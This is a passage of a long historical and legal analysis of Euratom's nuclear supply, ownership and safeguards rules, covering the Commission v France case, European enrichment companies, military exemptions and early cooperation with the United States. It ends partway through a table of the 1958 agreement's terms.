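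In May 2025 the Commission published a roadmap for ending Russian energy imports. It proposed trade measures against Russian enriched uranium, and restrictions on new contracts that need the Agency's signature and cover Russian uranium, enriched uranium or other nuclear materials. Existing contracts could continue. In June the Commission proposed legislation on gas and oil but postponed the nuclear part. The regulation that the Parliament and the Council adopted in January 2026 phases out Russian gas but does not cover uranium.

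The KLE judgments suggest that the Agency could refuse some of these contracts without new legislation, because the courts have accepted diversification as a ground. A complete ban would go further than the precedent. In 1994 the Agency kept one region's share within a range, which the Commission defended partly because it left room for individual cases. Diversification is a reason to buy less from Russia, but it does not by itself explain why a utility with several suppliers should buy nothing there.

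Much of the enrichment trade also doesn't need the Agency's signature, because a utility that sends its own uranium to a Russian plant to be enriched only has to notify the Agency. Article 75 lets the Commission prevent such processing abroad if it thinks the work would be inefficient, unsafe or wasteful of material, but it does not mention dependence on a hostile supplier. An Agency ban on purchases of Russian enriched uranium might therefore lead some utilities to supply their own uranium and pay Russia only to enrich it. Trade measures could cover both arrangements, but the Commission needs the support of member governments to adopt them.

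## Did the supply and ownership rules shape national civil programmes?

Euratom's ownership and supply rules had little influence on which reactors its members built, who enriched their uranium or whether they reprocessed their spent fuel. France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands made different choices under the same rules, mostly for national reasons. From 1965 the French government treated the supply rules as no longer binding. The Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971, but many French contracts were still not reaching the Supply Agency in 1993. The rules' main effect was on the terms on which utilities bought fuel.

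### Reactors, fuel and reprocessing in four countries

These were the main choices of the four countries up to about 1990:

| Country | Reactors | Enrichment | Reprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Its own natural-uranium design, then light-water reactors under an American licence | Mainly its own plants and Eurodif, a French-led company | Its own plants at Marcoule and La Hague |
| West Germany | Mostly light-water reactors, at first under American licences | American and Soviet plants, then also Urenco, a company it shared with Britain and the Netherlands | A pilot plant at Karlsruhe, then mainly plants in France and Britain |
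| Italy | One British natural-uranium reactor and several American-designed light-water reactors | American plants, and a share in Eurodif | Mainly in Britain |
| Netherlands | Two light-water reactors, one of American and one of German design | Urenco and foreign plants | France and Britain |

Most of the differences between the French, West German and Italian programmes go back to conditions that existed before the Euratom treaty. France had its own uranium but no enrichment plant, so it began with natural-uranium reactors. West Germany had neither and, as Skogmar notes, needed a foreign partner. American companies offered German manufacturers a licence to build light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and need enriched uranium, and the American government offered the fuel. Italy bought its first three power stations from one British and two American suppliers.

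Companies moved away from natural uranium, although they could own it outright until plutonium formed in it. In 1969 even France gave up its natural-uranium design for light-water reactors, which promised cheaper electricity, and so committed its future power stations to fuel that the Community would own. If companies had strongly disliked Community ownership, they would have had a reason to prefer natural uranium. The French utility had little to lose from the change because it had an unlimited right to use the Community's fuel.

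The supply rules could have shaped national programmes more than they did. In 1959 the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the state body that ran most of France's nuclear work, offered to supply the Community with enriched uranium. The Euratom Commission turned the offer down because of the price, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971* (1971). The other members bought American fuel under Euratom's 1958 agreement with the United States. A rule requiring utilities to buy European fuel first might have given France customers for a civil enrichment industry years earlier, at the expense of German and Italian electricity users. The Agency never applied such a rule, and the Portuguese mining company ENU later learned that the treaty did not require one.

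Governments also remained free to abandon nuclear power. The treaty tasked the Community with creating the conditions for "the speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries", but gave it no power to make a member build a reactor or keep one running. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. In 1998 a new German government decided to abandon nuclear power. Germany was then the EU's second-largest producer of it, according to *Rapport d'information*, a report for the French Senate (de Montesquiou, 2000). German utilities could not have used their right to Community fuel to keep a reactor open.

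### Urenco and Eurodif

By the late 1960s utilities across Western Europe were ordering light-water reactors, and nearly all of them depended on the United States for enrichment. The Six had decided against a common enrichment plant in 1957, but the treaty still offered a way to build one. Its fifth chapter lets the Council set up a "joint undertaking", a company with its own legal personality, for projects of special importance to the Community. No enrichment plant was ever set up this way, but several German power stations and a Franco-Belgian one at Chooz took the status, which could bring tax advantages. The Community has since used it for fusion. Grunwald describes the joint undertaking in Barcelona through which Euratom contributes to ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France.

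Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands instead signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Each had been developing the gas centrifuge, and they agreed to combine their work in a group of companies that became Urenco. A committee of the three governments supervises the group and controls who may receive its technology, and its decisions must be unanimous. Urenco built plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, and later at Gronau in Germany.

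France preferred gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through thousands of porous barriers. It already used the method in its military plant at Pierrelatte. In 1973 it founded Eurodif with Belgian, Italian, Spanish and Swedish partners. Sweden soon withdrew and Iran acquired an indirect share. Eurodif's plant opened in 1979 at Tricastin in southern France. Diffusion uses dozens of times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same separation, so the plant needed most of the output of the nuclear power station next door.

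A single plant owned by Euratom would have required France and West Germany to agree on a technology, and each had already invested in a different one. It would also have left out two useful partners, Britain and Spain, which joined the Community only in 1973 and 1986. With separate treaties and companies, each government could choose its partners, and those that paid could keep control of the technology and claim a share of the output. But the Community ended up with two large enrichment companies when one might have been enough for its utilities.

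The Community owned the enriched uranium but not the centrifuges or diffusion barriers used to make it, and the Agency had no say in how much capacity the companies built. France also held that enrichment was only processing, which did not need the Agency's signature, and applied this view to Eurodif. Much of the largest enrichment business in the Community therefore stayed outside the Agency's control.

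Euratom's role was again limited when Areva, the French group that controlled Eurodif, wanted to replace diffusion with centrifuges. Areva agreed to buy joint control of the Enrichment Technology Company, the Urenco subsidiary that made the centrifuges. In April 2004 France, Sweden and Germany asked the European Commission (2004) to examine the purchase under the EU's ordinary merger rules, and the Commission did so purely as a competition authority. Areva also needed the consent of the three Almelo governments, who gave it in a new treaty with France in 2005.

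### A clause that expired without a decision

The drafters knew they were making rules for an industry that barely existed, and in Article 76 they provided for a review. The Council could amend the supply chapter at any time by a unanimous vote. Seven years after the treaty took effect, it could also "confirm these provisions in their entirety". If it did not, it was to adopt "new provisions", again unanimously. The article did not specify which rules would apply if the Council did neither.

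The seven years ended on 31 December 1964. On 28 November the Commission gave the Council a proposal to amend the chapter. At the same meeting, the French representative warned that unless the Council confirmed the existing rules by the end of the year, France would regard the legal position as completely uncertain. The Council discussed the proposal early in 1965 and consulted the Parliament, but took no decision.

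In November 1965, while France was boycotting Council meetings over a wider dispute about the Community's powers, its government told French companies that the supply chapter no longer applied. *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (1971) cites a letter from one of those companies as evidence. France also stopped proposing members for the Agency's advisory committee and stopped sending the annual reports on uranium prospecting that the treaty required.

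The CEA then began to trade without the Agency. It bought 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from a nuclear centre at Kahl in West Germany, 116 kilograms of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company and more plutonium from Canada. It sold about 2,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.7 per cent to Italy's nuclear research committee. It also agreed to process uranium from South Africa without notifying the Agency. These were modest amounts for a power programme, since a large modern reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. But three of the deals involved organisations or material from other member states, so the Agency missed trade inside the Community as well as imports.

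Euratom's safeguards inspectors, not the Agency, discovered the deals, mainly in 1968, because France still accepted inspection of its civil material. The Commission wrote to the CEA in April 1969, and the CEA replied that it was only following government policy. After a further exchange with the French government, the Commission sued France in March 1971. According to Roemer, this was the first dispute over Euratom law between a Community institution and a member state to reach the Court.

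### Commission v France

France's main argument was that the chapter had lapsed. It said the confirmation procedure would be pointless if six years of inaction by the Council had the same effect as a vote to confirm the rules. It also argued that the Commission should have sued the Council for failing to act. At the very least, France said, the law was unclear, and the Court should not condemn a government for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

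The Commission replied that the treaty's drafters would have included an expiry date if they had wanted one. It also argued that the voting rules made sense only if the chapter was still in force. The Council could confirm the chapter by simple majority but needed unanimity to adopt new rules, and it would be odd if a simple majority could revive rules that had already lapsed. France replied, fairly, that the Commission had never asked the Council to hold a vote to confirm the chapter.

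On 14 December 1971 the European Court of Justice ruled for the Commission on the main point. It held that nobody could presume parts of the treaty had lapsed. The member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and had given it real powers by limiting their own. Those powers could return to them only under an express provision of the treaty, and Article 76 was not one. The article existed so that the Council could adapt the supply system, and leaving the Community with no system would defeat that purpose. Until the Council decided otherwise, the old rules remained in force "on a temporary basis".

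The judges also rejected France's argument from uncertainty, because France could have used the treaty's own procedures to resolve the uncertainty, for instance by suing the Council for failing to act. They held that it did not matter whether the French deals had harmed anyone. The Commission lost only its complaint about the annual reports, because the CEA's published reports contained much of the information and the Commission had never asked for more.

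The wording of Article 76 settled the case less clearly than the judgment might suggest. *Permanence of Powers*, a 1973 article by Brush, a lawyer at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, drew attention to Roemer's comparison of the language versions. The German and Dutch texts showed plainly that the chapter could not have ended on 1 January 1965, while the French and Italian texts were less clear. Brush thought the ruling important because the judges relied on the nature of the Community and applied their reasoning to a minor body. If even the Supply Agency's powers could not lapse through silence, presumably neither could those of the Council and the Commission.

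The Court's reasoning is persuasive. Under the French reading, any single member could have ended the supply chapter if its partners did not find a majority to confirm it, so a government that wanted to escape the common rules would have had a reason to make the review fail. But the ruling also removed most of the pressure to update the rules. Governments that were content with the old chapter could now keep it by doing nothing, which France had accused some of them of wanting. The Council has never confirmed the chapter, so its "temporary" extension has lasted more than sixty years.

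### French practice after the judgment

France accepted in time that the chapter was in force but went on keeping many contracts from the Agency. The European Parliament's study *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2002) draws on an internal Commission memorandum of 29 October 1993, which lists three kinds of French contract that escaped the normal procedure:

- France did not submit contracts between linked companies, and practically all French nuclear companies were linked.
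- Cogema, the state-owned fuel company, did not submit its purchases, because France did not regard it as a "user" under the treaty.
- France treated enrichment contracts as processing.

EDF, the state utility, submitted to the Agency many of its direct contracts with suppliers outside the Community. But a French reactor could run on uranium that Cogema had bought abroad and Eurodif had enriched, without the Agency signing any of the contracts. The Commission considered practice in the other member states broadly acceptable.

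The Agency received KLE's contract for cheap uranium one month after that memorandum. So when KLE complained that other users were bypassing the Agency, the Commission's own officials had already recorded where the largest gap was. The complaint was better founded than the Commission's reply implied.

France and the Commission eventually negotiated a settlement. The Agency drafted a confidential memorandum of understanding in 1998, and an exchange of letters between a French minister and the energy commissioner brought it into force in June 2000. According to a note that France sent to the other governments, the memorandum distinguishes between contracts the Agency signs, contracts it signs in part and contracts it is only told about. The Commission did not sue France a second time over these practices. It gained information about contracts it had not been seeing, and in exchange France,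 the Community's largest nuclear power, got rules tailored to its industry.

The Court ruled in 1971 that the chapter still bound France. Its 2006 ruling largely vindicated France on enrichment, because it found that the chapter covered less than the Commission had claimed.

### Five failed revisions

The Commission proposed new supply rules in 1964, 1975, 1979, 1982 and 1984. The first proposal was still before the Council when Roemer gave his opinion in 1971, and he saw no end to the negotiations. At that time France wanted looser rules than the Commission had proposed. France claimed that some other governments preferred the existing chapter because it spared them from thinking about long-term supply and might be useful in a crisis. The Council did not agree to the 1975 and 1979 proposals either.

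The most radical proposal, made in December 1982, would have abolished both the Agency's right of option and its exclusive right to conclude contracts. Companies would have traded freely, while the Agency monitored and analysed the market. In place of the monopoly, the Commission wanted a general ban on restricting the movement of civil nuclear material between member states, with exceptions that it would set itself. It also wanted the Community to negotiate supply agreements with other countries.

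The European Parliament had to give an opinion before the Council could act. Felice Ippolito, an Italian member who reported on the proposal for the Parliament's energy committee, objected that it served the most powerful nuclear countries. The proposal covered only material for civil and non-explosive use and dropped the old ban on discrimination. Ippolito feared that Britain and France, which had nuclear weapons, would enjoy a privileged market. In May 1984 the Parliament asked the Commission to revise the text.

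Several governments attached their own conditions to exports of sensitive material, to keep it from spreading to countries without nuclear weapons, and they did not want the Commission to decide when those conditions could apply inside the Community. The Commission's revised text of 1984 gave that decision to the Council, acting unanimously. It also let a government take emergency measures to protect its essential security, but the Commission or another member state could challenge misuse of this right in court.

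On 20 November 1984 the ten member states announced common rules for transferring plutonium and highly enriched uranium between them. They had agreed on these rules, the London Directives, through their foreign-policy cooperation, outside the Euratom treaty. The Commission hoped the agreement would make its own proposal easier to accept, since the proposal would mainly turn existing policy into Community law. Instead, some governments saw less need for the proposal, because they had solved the most urgent problem without giving the Commission or the Court a role in their security decisions.

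The Council never debated the revised text, so no government had to veto it in public. In 1985 the commissioner responsible met French, British and German representatives and found little prospect of a unanimous vote. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 then changed the politics. In September, Ippolito wrote that the public wanted stricter nuclear controls and that discussing looser supply rules would be misplaced. A scandal over bribery and mislabelled nuclear waste at the German transport company Transnuklear ended the Commission's remaining discussions.

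Later governments avoided the subject at successive conferences on the European treaties. The Parliament's study attributes this above all to the unanimity rule and to France, which firmly resisted any reform of the Euratom treaty. France had reason to fear that discussing the supply chapter would open the whole treaty to discussion at a time when several members opposed nuclear power. Grunwald records that Germany, Ireland, Hungary, Austria and Sweden called for a conference to update the Euratom treaty when the EU adopted the Treaty of Lisbon. The Lisbon changes left Euratom's nuclear provisions as they were.

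The supply system changed through the Agency's own rules, which need the Commission's approval but not a Council vote. This was quicker than amending the treaty, but it left a wide gap between the treaty's text and how companies bought uranium.

### Dead letters or equal access?

Many observers have concluded from that gap that the supply chapter had no practical effect. France told the Court in 1971 that the other members had always applied it in a "purely formal" way. The Court of Auditors, which checks the Community's accounts, called the Agency's position unsatisfactory in its report for 1989 because the Agency mainly approved contracts that companies had already signed. De Montesquiou's report for the French Senate calls the application of the rules lax and their revision impossible. Wolf, in *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* (2011), notes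 that some scholars call Euratom the "failed Community" and that Europeans mostly treat nuclear energy as a national matter.

They are right about much of the chapter. The Agency never bought the Community's output under its right of option, set prices or built commercial stocks. The Commission never created the emergency stocks that the treaty allowed. Utilities and governments arranged most of their fuel supply as they would have without these powers.

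The Commission argued that the Agency secured equal access to American enriched uranium when the United States was almost the only supplier. The Agency surveyed users before Euratom negotiated each increase in the American supply. It also took part in negotiating the terms with the American authorities and the users. American contracts could run for twenty to twenty-five years, and the Commission said that every contract it had approved allowed the buyer to give notice. France answered that there was never any joint buying, because the American authorities wanted the name of each user and the purpose of each purchase. It added that one member state had obtained uranium for a stockpile without the Agency telling other users, who might have wanted the same.

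The judges accepted that the Agency had not created a market price, but held that its involvement was "such as to guarantee" equal access for users in different member states. That is hard to verify because orders never exceeded the American limit, so the Agency did not have to choose between buyers. The surveys may have helped to keep the limit high enough. But the larger countries, West Germany, France and Italy, also had their own nuclear agreements with the United States, so they would probably have obtained fuel without the Agency. A small utility in a country with less influence in Washington had more to gain from a common intermediary.

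There is less evidence that the supply chapter created a common market. The Commission wrote in 1993 that market forces supplied the Community with nuclear material and that the London Directives kept sensitive material moving between member states. Companies and governments had arranged both without relying on the Agency's monopoly.

The chapter did limit what governments could do alone. In 1978 Belgium asked the Court whether member states could join a planned international convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage without the Community. The Court ruled that the Community had to take part in negotiating and carrying out the convention, partly because its rules on imports, exports and storage would affect the Agency's exclusive right over foreign supplies. The ruling gave the Commission a place in the talks, but it did not stop any government from guarding its plants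 as it wished.

The Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts also proved more useful than its critics expected. For about thirty years it was almost a formality. The Agency would have lost it if France had won in 1971 or the Council had adopted the 1982 proposal. Instead, the Agency kept the right and later used it to stop KLE's purchase.

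## Did common ownership restrain nuclear weapons programmes?

Euratom's ownership of nuclear material is not known to have stopped or slowed any weapons programme. France tested its first bomb two years after the treaty took effect, and the Community had no claim on the plutonium in it. West Germany never built a bomb, and Euratom's inspectors probably helped prevent it from doing so, but their powers came from the treaty's safeguards chapter and would have been the same without Community ownership.

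### Where the Community's title stops

Under Article 86, Community ownership lasts only as long as material is under safeguards, and Article 84 exempts material for defence from safeguards once special processing has begun. A government can therefore end the Community's ownership by starting to process the material for military use. The treaty does not require the Commission's permission or a Council vote for this.

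Suppose the utility in the earlier example is French. The Community owns the ten kilograms of plutonium in the utility's spent fuel, and still owns it after a reprocessing plant has separated it. If the French government then wanted the plutonium for warheads, the Community's title would end when the military processing began.

But this utility bought its uranium from Canada, which exports uranium only for peaceful use. Euratom has accepted non-proliferation commitments in an agreement with Canada, so the Commission would have to object. It could not object on that ground if the uranium had come from a French mine.

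Article 84 also forbids inspectors to discriminate by intended use, so an operator who declares a military purpose and keeps to it has not broken the safeguards rules.

Mildenstein, a Commission legal officer writing in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), explains that the exemption covers military material in states with nuclear weapons, while all material in the other member states stays under safeguards. Article 84 itself does not make this distinction, which now applies because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Under the Euratom treaty alone, any of the six founding members could have claimed the exemption in 1958. The exemption also covers other military uses, such as fuel for submarines.

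### France's plutonium bomb and its enrichment plant

The French weapons programme began before Euratom. According to Skogmar, the government permitted secret studies of a nuclear weapon and a submarine at the end of 1954 and set aside secret funds in May 1955. In July 1956 ministers assured parliament that Euratom would not interfere with this work, and the deputies endorsed the project by 332 votes to 181.

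France made the plutonium for its first bombs at Marcoule, in reactors that ran on natural uranium. The Community never owned that uranium, because it was source material. On a strict reading, though, the military exemption begins only with special processing, so the Community may have owned some of the plutonium that formed in the uranium after the treaty took effect, while it was still in the used fuel. This made no practical difference, because France could end that ownership whenever it chose to extract the plutonium for a weapon.

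France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. Euratom's inspectors were just starting their visits, and the Supply Agency did not open until June. Starting earlier would not have helped the inspectors, because they had no authority over material that France was processing for defence.

France also wanted highly enriched uranium, which Skogmar describes as much preferable to plutonium for hydrogen bombs. It built its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, which began producing weapon-grade uranium in 1967. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The refusals of European money and American technology may have slowed the programme, but neither refusal depended on who owned the uranium.

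A common enrichment plant might have restrained France more than common ownership did. Under Article 63, a joint undertaking's statutes determine who receives the material it produces, so the other members could have insisted on peaceful use as a condition of building the plant. Without such a condition, Article 84 would have let France use its share for military purposes.

Euratom did affect the civil side of the French programme, where its inspectors discovered the undeclared purchases that led to the 1971 court case. Inspection made it harder for France to secretly move foreign material from power stations to weapons. But France had little need to do this, because it had its own uranium and military plants.

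### The Jason reactor

The Court of Justice extended the military exclusion in 2005, in a case about radioactive waste. From 1962 to 1996 the British defence ministry ran a small reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London. The navy used it to train staff and to support research for its nuclear submarines. When the ministry dismantled the reactor, Britain refused to give the Commission data on the waste. The Commission had asked for the data under Article 37, which is meant to prevent one member state from contaminating another.

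According to InforMEA, an online library of environmental law, the Commission argued that protecting people from radiation was a single aim and had to cover every source of danger, civil or military. Britain replied that the whole treaty covered only civil uses of nuclear energy. France intervened on Britain's side (InforMEA 2005). The advocate general recommended requiring governments to hand over such data unless this endangered essential security interests, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

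On 12 April 2005 the Court ruled for Britain in case C-61/03. The judges noted the references to peace and the peaceful development of atomic energy in the Euratom treaty's preamble, but relied mainly on a comparison with the Common Market treaty, which the same six states had signed on the same day. That treaty contained exceptions to protect national defence, while the Euratom treaty had no general exception for defence. The judges concluded that the drafters had not needed one because the Euratom treaty did not cover military activities at all.

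This reasoning is open to doubt. Article 84 appears to make an exception for defence, which the drafters would hardly have needed if no part of the treaty applied to military material. A narrower reading would apply that exception only to the safeguards and ownership rules, leaving the health rules in force for military reactors. But the Court's reading is now the law, and the Court followed the same approach in another case against Britain in 2006. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the judges suggested the Commission might be able to demand the data under a different article, though it would need the Council's support.

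The ruling removed any remaining argument that ownership might give the Community a say over material in military use. The only open question is when a use becomes military. Under Article 84, that happens when special processing begins. The Court did not need to decide the timing because the Jason reactor had been military throughout.

### Material that Britain withdrew

Britain had possessed nuclear weapons for two decades when it joined Euratom in 1973. Its civil plants came under Euratom inspection that January, according to Hansard for March 1983. Britain later also invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect them, to show other countries that inspection would not put their industries at a disadvantage. *BREXATOM* (2019) describes the resulting agreement between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA, which took effect in August 1978, as the first of its kind with a nuclear-weapon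 state. It let Britain exclude material only for reasons of national security.

Britain made frequent use of this right. By July 1998 it had given notice of 591 withdrawals, a minister told parliament in Hansard (1998). An answer in 1994 had counted 571 since May 1979, according to Hansard. That was about 38 a year:

571 ÷ 15 years ≈ 38

The later count starts from a slightly earlier date, so Britain gave notice of at most 20 more withdrawals over roughly the next four years, or about five a year.

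Most of the withdrawals either were temporary, with material going to defence ministry sites for processing and then returning to civil plants, or involved materials such as depleted uranium for radiation shields. A minister confirmed in June 1989 that some withdrawals had been permanent but refused to give details (Hansard). In May 1990 another minister said that Euratom and the IAEA received the details in strict confidence (Hansard), so Euratom could know what was leaving without the public knowing.

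Britain gave notice when it withdrew material from safeguards and did not need the Community's consent. The Community lost its title to any plutonium or enriched uranium withdrawn for military use, and would have regained it if the material came back under safeguards. The number of notices provides little evidence about weapons, because a few grams for a laboratory counted the same as a large shipment.

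In its 1998 defence review, the British government limited future withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for explosives. It then gave parliament a paper listing past withdrawals by year, material, quantity and purpose, according to Hansard (2000). Britain has kept publishing the figures since leaving Euratom. *Withdrawals for 2025*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear inspectorate, includes five grams of uranium for laboratory analysis. Britain set the limit itself and has kept it since Community ownership ended there.

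France does not appear to have published a comparable count. Euratom inspects all civil material in France, while the IAEA inspects only certain civil sites under a voluntary agreement.

### West Germany's promise

Skogmar argues that Euratom turned out to be mainly a way to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons until it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though he admits that this is a simplification. His study covers the negotiations of 1955 to 1957 and names no German weapons project that Euratom discovered or stopped, so it is better evidence of what governments hoped Euratom would do than of what its inspectors later achieved.

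The best reason to take his argument seriously is that Adenauer's 1954 promise had large gaps. It applied only to production on West German territory, and it was attached to the treaty of the Western European Union, a defence pact valid until 1998. The pact had its own arms control agency, but it never carried out nuclear inspections.

Euratom supplied the missing inspectors. To make a bomb from plutonium in its civil reactors, West Germany would have had to either deceive inspectors who kept accounts of the plutonium or take it out of safeguards by declaring a defence purpose. Its allies would have known from such a declaration that it was breaking its promise. The promise gave the inspectors' findings a political meaning that the Euratom treaty alone did not.

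This arrangement did not cover a bomb made with partners abroad. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany, France and Italy discussed developing nuclear weapons together. A joint plant in France would have complied with Adenauer's promise, and Article 84 would have exempted its military material from Euratom's control. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after returning to power in 1958 because he wanted a bomb under French control.

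West Germany also had reasons not to want its own bomb. American troops protected it against the Soviet Union, and the United States was stationing large numbers of nuclear weapons in Europe while keeping a veto over their use. A German weapons programme would have put that protection at risk. Adenauer's alarm in 1956 about possible American troop cuts suggests how much he valued the protection.

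The United States could also have used its control of nuclear fuel to restrain weapons programmes. Its agreements with individual countries let American inspectors check that exported material stayed in peaceful use, and required American consent before anyone passed it on. Without Euratom, American inspectors would probably have checked most of West Germany's enriched fuel. They might have missed a reactor built and fuelled without American help, but Euratom's safeguards covered all civil nuclear material, including ore.

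American protection and pressure were probably the main reasons West Germany did not try to build a bomb. Euratom's inspectors made it harder to start a weapons programme secretly, and Strauss may have resisted strong common controls partly for this reason.

### What the inspectors can do

The Commission must consult a government only before an inspector's first visit to its country. National officials may accompany the inspector but may not cause delays. If waiting for the Court would be dangerous, the Commission can order an inspection itself and ask the Court's president to approve it afterwards.

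The Commission must also approve the techniques a plant uses to reprocess spent fuel, as far as safeguards require. This gives it a say over the stage at which plutonium becomes available for weapons. The IAEA has no comparable power to authorise what operators do.

The Commission can warn a company, take away special benefits such as financial or technical help, withdraw its nuclear material, or put it under an outside administrator, chosen jointly with the member state, for up to four months. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. If a government is responsible for a breach, the Commission can set it a deadline and then go straight to the Court, without the preliminary exchange of arguments that EU law normally requires.

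Mildenstein lists eight cases in which the Commission has imposed a penalty. Seven ended in warnings, four to British organisations, two to Spanish ones and one to a French one. In the eighth, in August 1990, the Commission put the German fuel company Advanced Nuclear Fuels under an administrator. The company sued, and in 1993 the Court confirmed that the Commission could punish past breaches as well as continuing ones.

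None of the eight companies or institutions lost its material. All the cases date from 1990 or later, so the Commission imposed no formal penalties in the years when, according to Skogmar, Euratom was monitoring West Germany. Operators may have followed the rules, or inspectors may have corrected problems without formal action.

Inspectors announce most of their visits in advance. They made 82 visits unannounced or with at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021, some of them jointly with the IAEA. They do not routinely test the surroundings for radioactive traces of undeclared work. They are therefore better able to detect that declared plutonium is missing than to find a secret plant.

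### The IAEA joins the inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection. Euratom's members had secured wording that let states negotiate with the IAEA as a group, because they wanted to keep their own inspection system. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 but would not ratify it until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how to share the inspection work.

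In 1973 the IAEA and Euratom reached an agreement with the seven Community members without nuclear weapons (Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands). West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1975, together with Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Euratom's inspectors had made it easier for West Germany to accept a binding ban, because its companies could keep dealing with inspectors they already knew.

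The agreement took effect in 1977, but it did not settle which organisation should have the main responsibility for safeguards in Western Europe. Howlett (1990), in *The IAEA-EURATOM Safeguards Relationship in Practice*, describes a long-running argument over this question. The IAEA had a reason to resist a secondary role, because Euratom's members would then largely be inspecting themselves. Krige (2015), in *Euratom and the IAEA*, calls this privilege a burden on the IAEA from its beginnings.

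At some plants IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's inspectors at work, and at others they formed joint teams, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union*. In the 1990s the IAEA and Euratom adopted a "New Partnership Approach" intended to cut costs and duplication.

IAEA inspectors, unlike Euratom's, check that nobody has diverted material to nuclear explosives. So after 1977 West Germany could no longer have satisfied inspectors by truthfully declaring that material was for a bomb. If the IAEA cannot rule out diversion, its board can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

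The IAEA has less power over companies than the Commission does. It cannot fine a fuel plant, put it under an administrator or take it to court. Its agreements provide for arbitration panels, but nobody has ever used one. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, attributes the Commission's unusual legal powers to the supranational character of European integration, without relying on ownership to explain them.

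### The same inspections without ownership

Suppose the Six had kept the safeguards chapter and dropped the ownership chapter, as Hallstein's proposal of 1956 would have allowed.

| Task | Power without ownership | What ownership adds |
|---|---|---|
| Entering plants and checking records | Articles 79 and 81 | Nothing |
| Approving reprocessing techniques | Article 78 | Nothing |
| Taking material from a company that breaks the rules | Article 83, which also covers natural uranium | Nothing |
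| Recovering material sent abroad without permission | Help from the foreign government | A possible property claim in a foreign court |
| Taking part in international agreements on nuclear security | The Community's safeguards and supply powers | A further legal argument |
| Stopping a member's military use | Only a foreign supplier's condition or another treaty | Nothing, because title ends |

The fifth row refers to the Court's 1978 ruling on the convention against nuclear theft and sabotage. The judges reasoned that any loss or misuse of the material concerned the Community because the Community owned it. They also relied on the Community's safeguards and supply powers, so it would probably have won a place in the talks even if it had not owned the material.

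Ownership gave the Community little power even over material that inspectors could reach. Under Article 80, the Commission can require a holder to deposit surplus plutonium with the Agency or in a supervised store, but the plutonium must be returned as soon as the holder asks, even though the Community owns it.

Euratom inspectors check natural uranium and foreign customers' enriched uranium, though the Community owns neither. The IAEA has inspected civil programmes in countries such as Canada and Japan for decades without owning their fuel. Sweden, which had large uranium deposits, studied nuclear weapons until the 1960s, but gave up the idea and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, before it joined Euratom in 1995.

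Common ownership may have helped restrain weapons programmes indirectly, if it made the United States more willing to trust Euratom's inspectors with American fuel. But by February 1957 Dulles described common ownership only as a preference, which suggests the Americans might have accepted the inspectors without it.

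## What did Euratom gain by dealing with the United States as one party?

Euratom's members bought American enriched uranium on credit, inspected it themselves and moved it across their common borders without American permission. From 1978 until 1996 they also put off an American demand for control over reprocessing, which they then accepted on mild terms. Community ownership simplified the first deal, in 1958, but American foreign policy and the size of Europe's nuclear industry mattered more.

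### Who may sign nuclear agreements

Articles 101 to 106 of the treaty govern the Community's dealings with other countries. Under Article 101, the Community can make agreements with foreign states, international organisations and foreign nationals on any subject within its powers. The Commission negotiates on the Council's instructions and needs the Council's approval, by qualified majority, to conclude an agreement. A single government therefore cannot block an agreement, though it can block a change to the supply chapter. Under Article 102, an agreement that member states join alongside the Community takes effect only after all the members involved have completed their national procedures.

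Article 103 limits the agreements members can sign on their own. A government must send the Commission a draft of any agreement on matters the treaty covers. The Commission has a month to object to clauses that would impede the treaty, and the government may not sign until it has met the objections or complied with a ruling from the Court. Article 104 stops companies from using foreign contracts to escape their treaty duties.

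The last two articles deal with agreements that members made before 1958. Article 105 protects them, and Article 106 requires governments to help the Commission transfer them to the Community as far as possible. Britain received similar protection when it joined in 1973. A minister cited this protection in Parliament to show that Britain's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were unaffected (Hansard, 1978).

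The Community did not become the "exclusive channel" for its members' foreign nuclear relations, as Mathijsen had expected. In 1958 the United States said it was willing to negotiate transfers, but it left its existing agreements with individual members in place. Countries that joined later brought more agreements, and in 1995 Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden still had their own with the United States.

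### The reactor programme of 1958

Euratom's Commission signed a memorandum with the United States on 29 May 1958, when the Community was less than five months old. The two sides planned to build a group of large American-designed power reactors in Europe. They gave their reasons in the Department of State Bulletin's *Memorandum of Understanding regarding the proposed Joint Nuclear Power Programme* (1958). Conventional energy cost more in Europe than in America, so nuclear power could compete there sooner. They expected Europe to get experienced suppliers and American industry to develop faster than it could at home.

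Senator John Pastore stated the commercial aim more bluntly when he opened a congressional hearing in January 1959, saying that American firms would manufacture the reactors (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom*, 1959).

The main terms are in Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), which the parties signed on 8 November:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Capacity | About 1,000 megawatts by the end of 1963, though two reactors could follow by the end of 1965 |
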